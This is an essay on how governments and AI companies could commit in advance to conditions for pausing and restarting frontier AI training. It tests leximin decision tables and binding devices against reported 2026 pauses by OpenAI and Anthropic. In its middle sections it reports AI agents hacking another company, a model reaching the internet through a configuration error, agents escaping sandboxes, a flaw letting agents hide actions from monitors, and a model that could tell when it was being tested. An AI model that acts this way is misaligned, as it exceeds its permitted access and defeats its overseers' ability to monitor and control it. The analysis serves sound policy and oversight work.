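According to Jaffray, one person's successive selves might cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. Neither reason necessarily applies to a government and its successor, which may have campaigned against the pause or for making it permanent. The earlier government can still limit the later one through law, treaty or an institution that its successor can't easily abolish.

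Suppose officials in the four-state example expect that their successors will value life without advanced AI more highly than they do, and will therefore stop for good even after a pass. If the officials leave their successors free to choose, the sorted outcomes are (0, 4, 4, 4). A pause that must end on a fixed date, whatever the tests show, gives (0, 0, 8, 9). A law that requires a restart after a pass and forbids one after a fail gives (0, 4, 8, 9).

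Leximin ranks the conditional law first and leaving successors free to decide second. A leximin government would rather leave the decision to successors it disagrees with than set a date that ignores the tests. Building now ranks last, with (0, 0, 0, 8), so every plan that begins with a pause ranks above it, whatever the successors do. Even a sophisticated government therefore pauses here, and the trap from the distinct-outcome case does not arise.

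The successors might depart from the plan because they divide a state in two, discover a state nobody had listed, add an option or rescore the outcomes. The table shows how four devices deal with these changes, assuming that the successors obey the device.

| Device | A state divided in two | A new state discovered | An option added late | Outcomes rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date, no renewal | Prevents the reversal | Allows no response | Prevents the reversal | Prevents the reversal |
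| Pause until set conditions are met | Prevents the reversal | Allows no response unless someone can amend the conditions | Prevents the reversal | Prevents the reversal |
| Partition agreed in advance | Prevents the reversal | Needs a procedure for adding rows | No effect | No effect |
| Outside body rules on restart | Prevents it only if the body must keep to the agreed list | Allows a response | Allows the body to consider it | Prevents it if the body keeps the original scores |

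A fixed expiry date is easy to check and hard to reinterpret, but it works only if it can't be renewed. If renewal is allowed, the date only changes what happens when the successors do nothing, and they can extend the pause for any reason. The law must also forbid lifting the pause early, since an expiry date alone doesn't prevent that. Even with both restrictions, the government in the four-state example resumes under visible danger.

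Conditions make the restart depend on evidence. They bind in both directions only if meeting them requires a restart, because a law that merely permits one leaves the successors free to extend the pause. Lim and Park mention a regulator who publishes the terms for approving a drug and then rejects one that has met them all. Conditions also have to cover unclear results, because if the tests can come out as neither a pass nor a fail, the successors will have to decide something the law didn't settle, and they can use any list they like.

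An agreed partition binds the successors least, because it fixes the rows but leaves the choice to them. They can still rescore survival without advanced AI and stop for good. Officials could publish the scores and options along with the rows, and leximin would then return the same verdict on the same table. Researchers do something similar when they publish a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their method of analysis before they see the data. Lim and Park observe that researchers sometimes drop such plans when the planned estimate is too noisy, so publishing a plan doesn't by itself guarantee that anyone will follow it.

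An outside body can respond to discoveries, which the other devices handle badly. If intelligence reports showed that a careless rival was about to finish a powerful system, a fixed date or set of conditions would keep the pause in place, but a body with discretion could lift it. That discretion also lets its members make the mistakes the government might have made, such as splitting rows or changing scores. People would probably blame them more for a catastrophe after a restart than for the gradual harms of delay, which would incline them to extend the pause.

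The devices work better together. The law can set conditions that require a restart after a pass, and publish the table behind them. The outside body then only has to decide whether a proposed change to the table reflects a discovery. It can ask for the date and source of the new information, and merge rows that no option or test distinguishes. If it accepts the change, the government ranks the plans again on the new table. Otherwise the original conditions stand. Successors can then revise the plan in response to new facts, but not because they have redescribed the problem or their tastes have changed. A successor with a large enough majority could still repeal the law, but would have to do so openly.

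## Applying the checks to the AI pauses of 2026

An earlier plan can bind a later decision only if somebody can tell when the later decision departs from it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training on safety grounds, so an observer can try the checks on real decisions. Neither company claims to use leximin, and nothing in their statements suggests that they do, so their pauses are not evidence for or against the rule. They show only how much an outsider could check from what a company publishes.

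In each case the observer wants to know what the company had planned, what evidence arrived, and whether the later choice followed the plan. If it didn't, the company may have revised its list of states, gained a new option or changed how it valued the outcomes.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models had already outgrown its control by then, this was a reversal. If not, Anthropic changed its plan before the condition for pausing was met. A leximin user with an unchanged table would have had no reason to do either.

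Anthropic's explanation began with the case of one developer pausing to put safety measures in place, which suggests a state in which rivals carry on. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so either it had left that state out, or it had considered it and later decided that pausing alone was worse than it had thought. An observer can't tell which, because the promise came without a list of states or a ranking of outcomes.

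RogerDearnaley, a commenter replying to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a version of a common argument against stopping alone. If a fast project has an 80 per cent chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and only a 60 per cent chance in anyone else's, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

A leximin user can't use those percentages. The table has four states, because Anthropic's project could go well or badly and so could the rival's. If success scores 9 and failure 0, carrying on gives (0, 0, 9, 9), and so does stopping and letting the rival continue. The two options tie, so a slight preference about who succeeds or who fails would decide between them. Anthropic would drop the pledge if it thought its own success slightly better than a rival's, but would keep the pledge if it also thought causing a catastrophe slightly worse than letting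 a rival cause one.

OpenAI addressed the same worry in its rules. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez takes this as a sign that voluntary restraint gives way to competition, which seems right. But if OpenAI relaxed its rules for this reason, it would at least be following its plan, and outsiders could check whether a competitor had made such a release.

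### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage, which follows pretraining on text prediction, a model learns from rewards for good results. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests to "assess model behavior, validate our safeguards, and establish more evidence of alignment". Alignment means that a model behaves as its makers intend.

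Starting the pause did not contradict any earlier plan. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards during development of a Critical model, so slowing Astra followed it. The existing plan did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI in effect admitted when it wrote that it now needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The attack was also a new event, with a date and a victim, rather than an old worry described more vividly.

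Whether the restart followed the plan is harder to judge. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place. But on 18 August OpenAI had also been waiting for more evidence of alignment. It could have met one condition without the other, because a secure training environment keeps a misbehaving model contained but doesn't show whether the model will misbehave.

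OpenAI did have some evidence that Astra was aligned. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 per cent of tests when OpenAI removed its production safeguards. However, Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe. This is the hidden-danger row of the four-state example, in which a dangerous system passes.

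The restart fits badly with a wait for more evidence if the testers' doubts reached OpenAI before 28 August, but well enough if they came later. An observer would need to know the dates and how much evidence OpenAI had meant to collect. Without a specified amount, almost any restart after some testing would have satisfied the stated condition.

### OpenAI's pause in September

Less than a month after the restart, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused again, this time stopping training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, a Russian report based on NBC News, says that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it warned there might be more pauses.

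During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training. According to the company's statement, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

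The choice to resume matched the plan, but the condition was OpenAI's own confidence, which only OpenAI could report on. An outsider could have checked a more specific condition, such as whether the agents failed to reach the internet when they attacked again after the patches. OpenAI reported something similar, that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and a plan written in advance would have had to specify whether those were acceptable.

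These tests also led to a choice that the four-state table lacks. OpenAI failed a test, repaired the faults and resumed, but the table allows only resuming or stopping for good. Repair is always a possible response to a failed test, so a planner who omits it can't later call it a new option. Repairing and resuming would score well if the repairs worked and 0 if they only hid the danger, so the table would need two rows for visible danger, one for each outcome.

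Even the length of the pause is uncertain. An eleven-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. But The Insider reports that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer, which would make the pause six days long. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) also connects the pause with mounting reports of rogue agents. The two dates could both be right if OpenAI stopped one run first and the others later. The cause of the pause matters more than its length, because an escape on 20 September was new evidence, while the review of summer incidents covered events from before the August restart.

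The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

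### Anthropic's delay until January

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks in the summer, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by one of its models during a British government test. The company disclosed the pause around the start of September, so outsiders had no earlier plan to compare it with.

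The delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November is a better case, because he described it before it ended and gave a date for the review. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei's essay, as StanislavKrym quotes it, says Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

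Under the plan, Anthropic starts pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and extends the delay if it isn't. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the delay as lasting until at least January, and Amodei set no deadline for ending it. In early December the review had not yet happened, so Anthropic had neither extended nor ended the delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses were over by then, apart from whatever smaller runs it was still holding back.

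Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence of effort, but we can't tell how many faults remain from the number fixed. Finding 18,000 could even be a reason to extend the delay, if it means the systems were in worse shape than Anthropic had assumed.

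The purpose of the delay may have shifted as well. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The only purpose Anthropic gave there was to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei's essay gives two purposes, security and alignment. Perhaps Anthropic just left alignment out of the filing. But if it added alignment between October and November, it made the conditions for restarting stricter after deciding to pause, and an observer would want to know whether it had learned something about alignment or had come to value it more.

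### What outsiders can't see

Tech Trenches makes the general objection most fully. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The blog's author had dismissed an earlier slowdown pledge in June, because it applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, but the author thinks it still leaves Anthropic a way out.

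A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the delay is real, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that faking a public promise would be so serious that someone inside Anthropic would probably reveal it. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. These arguments make a wholly invented delay unlikely, but they don't establish how long a real one lasted. Depending on the exact dates, the interval from November to January could be anywhere from the six weeks Anthropic promised to about thirteen.

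Amodei's reasons for the delay are believable. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that gives up that much time probably wants something for it. But a good motive for pausing is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do in January, when the pressure to catch up will be stronger.

His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also addresses the verification problem. It proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees, who could check whether a company follows its stated practices. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary standards to work better when such evaluators make them verifiable. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR.

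The access has been limited so far. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

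An evaluator who can see the training schedule could settle the complaint about dates by confirming when Anthropic planned to start and when it did, while revealing few of the company's secrets. The complaint about "satisfied" would remain, because an evaluator can't check a choice against an unwritten standard.

### Waiting periods and capability limits

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have both proposed rules for the whole industry. These are closer to plans in the sense used here, because each includes a condition.

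Amodei is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new, much more capable frontier model could contribute to research on improving future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for its own models, which may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt.

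A fixed date can't separate safe models from dangerous ones, so the agency could do that only through its power to extend. To be checkable, the law would have to specify which findings justify an extension and how many extensions are allowed. Otherwise the agency could let every model through on day 90 or hold every model back, and comply either way.

A leximin user who wanted a 90-day pause instead of a 14-day one would have to list a fault that takes about 90 days to find, just as listing one more detectable fault justified one more round of tests.

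Another of Amodei's principles would stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Here evidence does determine the choice. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. The rule would bind every frontier company in the country, which removes much of a company's excuse for abandoning a pledge it made alone. It would not bind foreign rivals, and Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first.

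In September, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. In November he proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces.

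Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not go past a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, as The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains. A staged plan with a number for stopping and a named achievement for continuing is much easier to represent on a decision tree than a promise to wait until satisfied. But the tree cannot be completed yet, because Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor when it would take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

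Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December by publishing his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated. He finds it excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while reinforcement learning made its model more dangerous. Unless the "other measurements" cover this, the table needs a state in which the danger grows and the limit is never reached.

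A developer might also meet the milestone at the first limit and no longer meet it halfway to the second. In a September essay, Pachocki explains that OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down while they work, and admits that the company can rely on this method less and less as models improve. The plan should specify whether a developer that no longer meets the milestone must stop again. Otherwise, officials could disagree about whether a second stop reverses the plan or follows it.

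Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AIs. That threat is a version of the outside catastrophe, and a plan that leaves it out could keep a leximin user at the first limit forever.

### A plan that would expose a reversal

Suppose Anthropic had published a plan like this one when it decided on its delay. The details are invented. The evaluators are outsiders with access to Anthropic's systems.

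| What the evaluators report in mid-January | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|
| Every item on the security list fixed and every alignment test passed | Starts pretraining by 31 January |
| An item still open, a test failed, or a result unclear | Waits six weeks, makes repairs and repeats all the checks, at most twice |
| The checks still not met after the second extension | Publishes a new plan before any pretraining |
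| A rival trains a comparable model without these safeguards | Keeps to the rows above |

With this table, anyone could recognise a reversal, such as starting pretraining with an item open or waiting into February after a clean report. The last row matters most because it covers the situation Anthropic pointed to in its February explanation. The company might prefer a different response in that row, such as starting early with the evaluators' agreement. Either response would work, as long as the company chose it before the rival moved.

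The plan would also need the original November date, or an evaluator's confirmation that one existed, because otherwise nobody could tell how long the delay had lasted. Anthropic would have to report the restart within days.

A reversal is easier to detect than to explain. To find the cause, an observer needs the company's list of the dangers it considered and its ranking of the outcomes, including uncomfortable comparisons such as whether losing the lead to a careless rival is better or worse than training a powerful model on systems that a thief could enter. A company that had answered this in November could not quietly reverse its answer in January. It would record later changes to the list or the ranking in a dated log, with the source of any new information, so that the observer could tell whether the company had learned something new or only changed its mind.

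Publishing a list of unfixed security faults would help attackers, so Anthropic could give the full document to the evaluators and publish only its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone altered it. The evaluators could then confirm in January that they were judging the restart against the November version.
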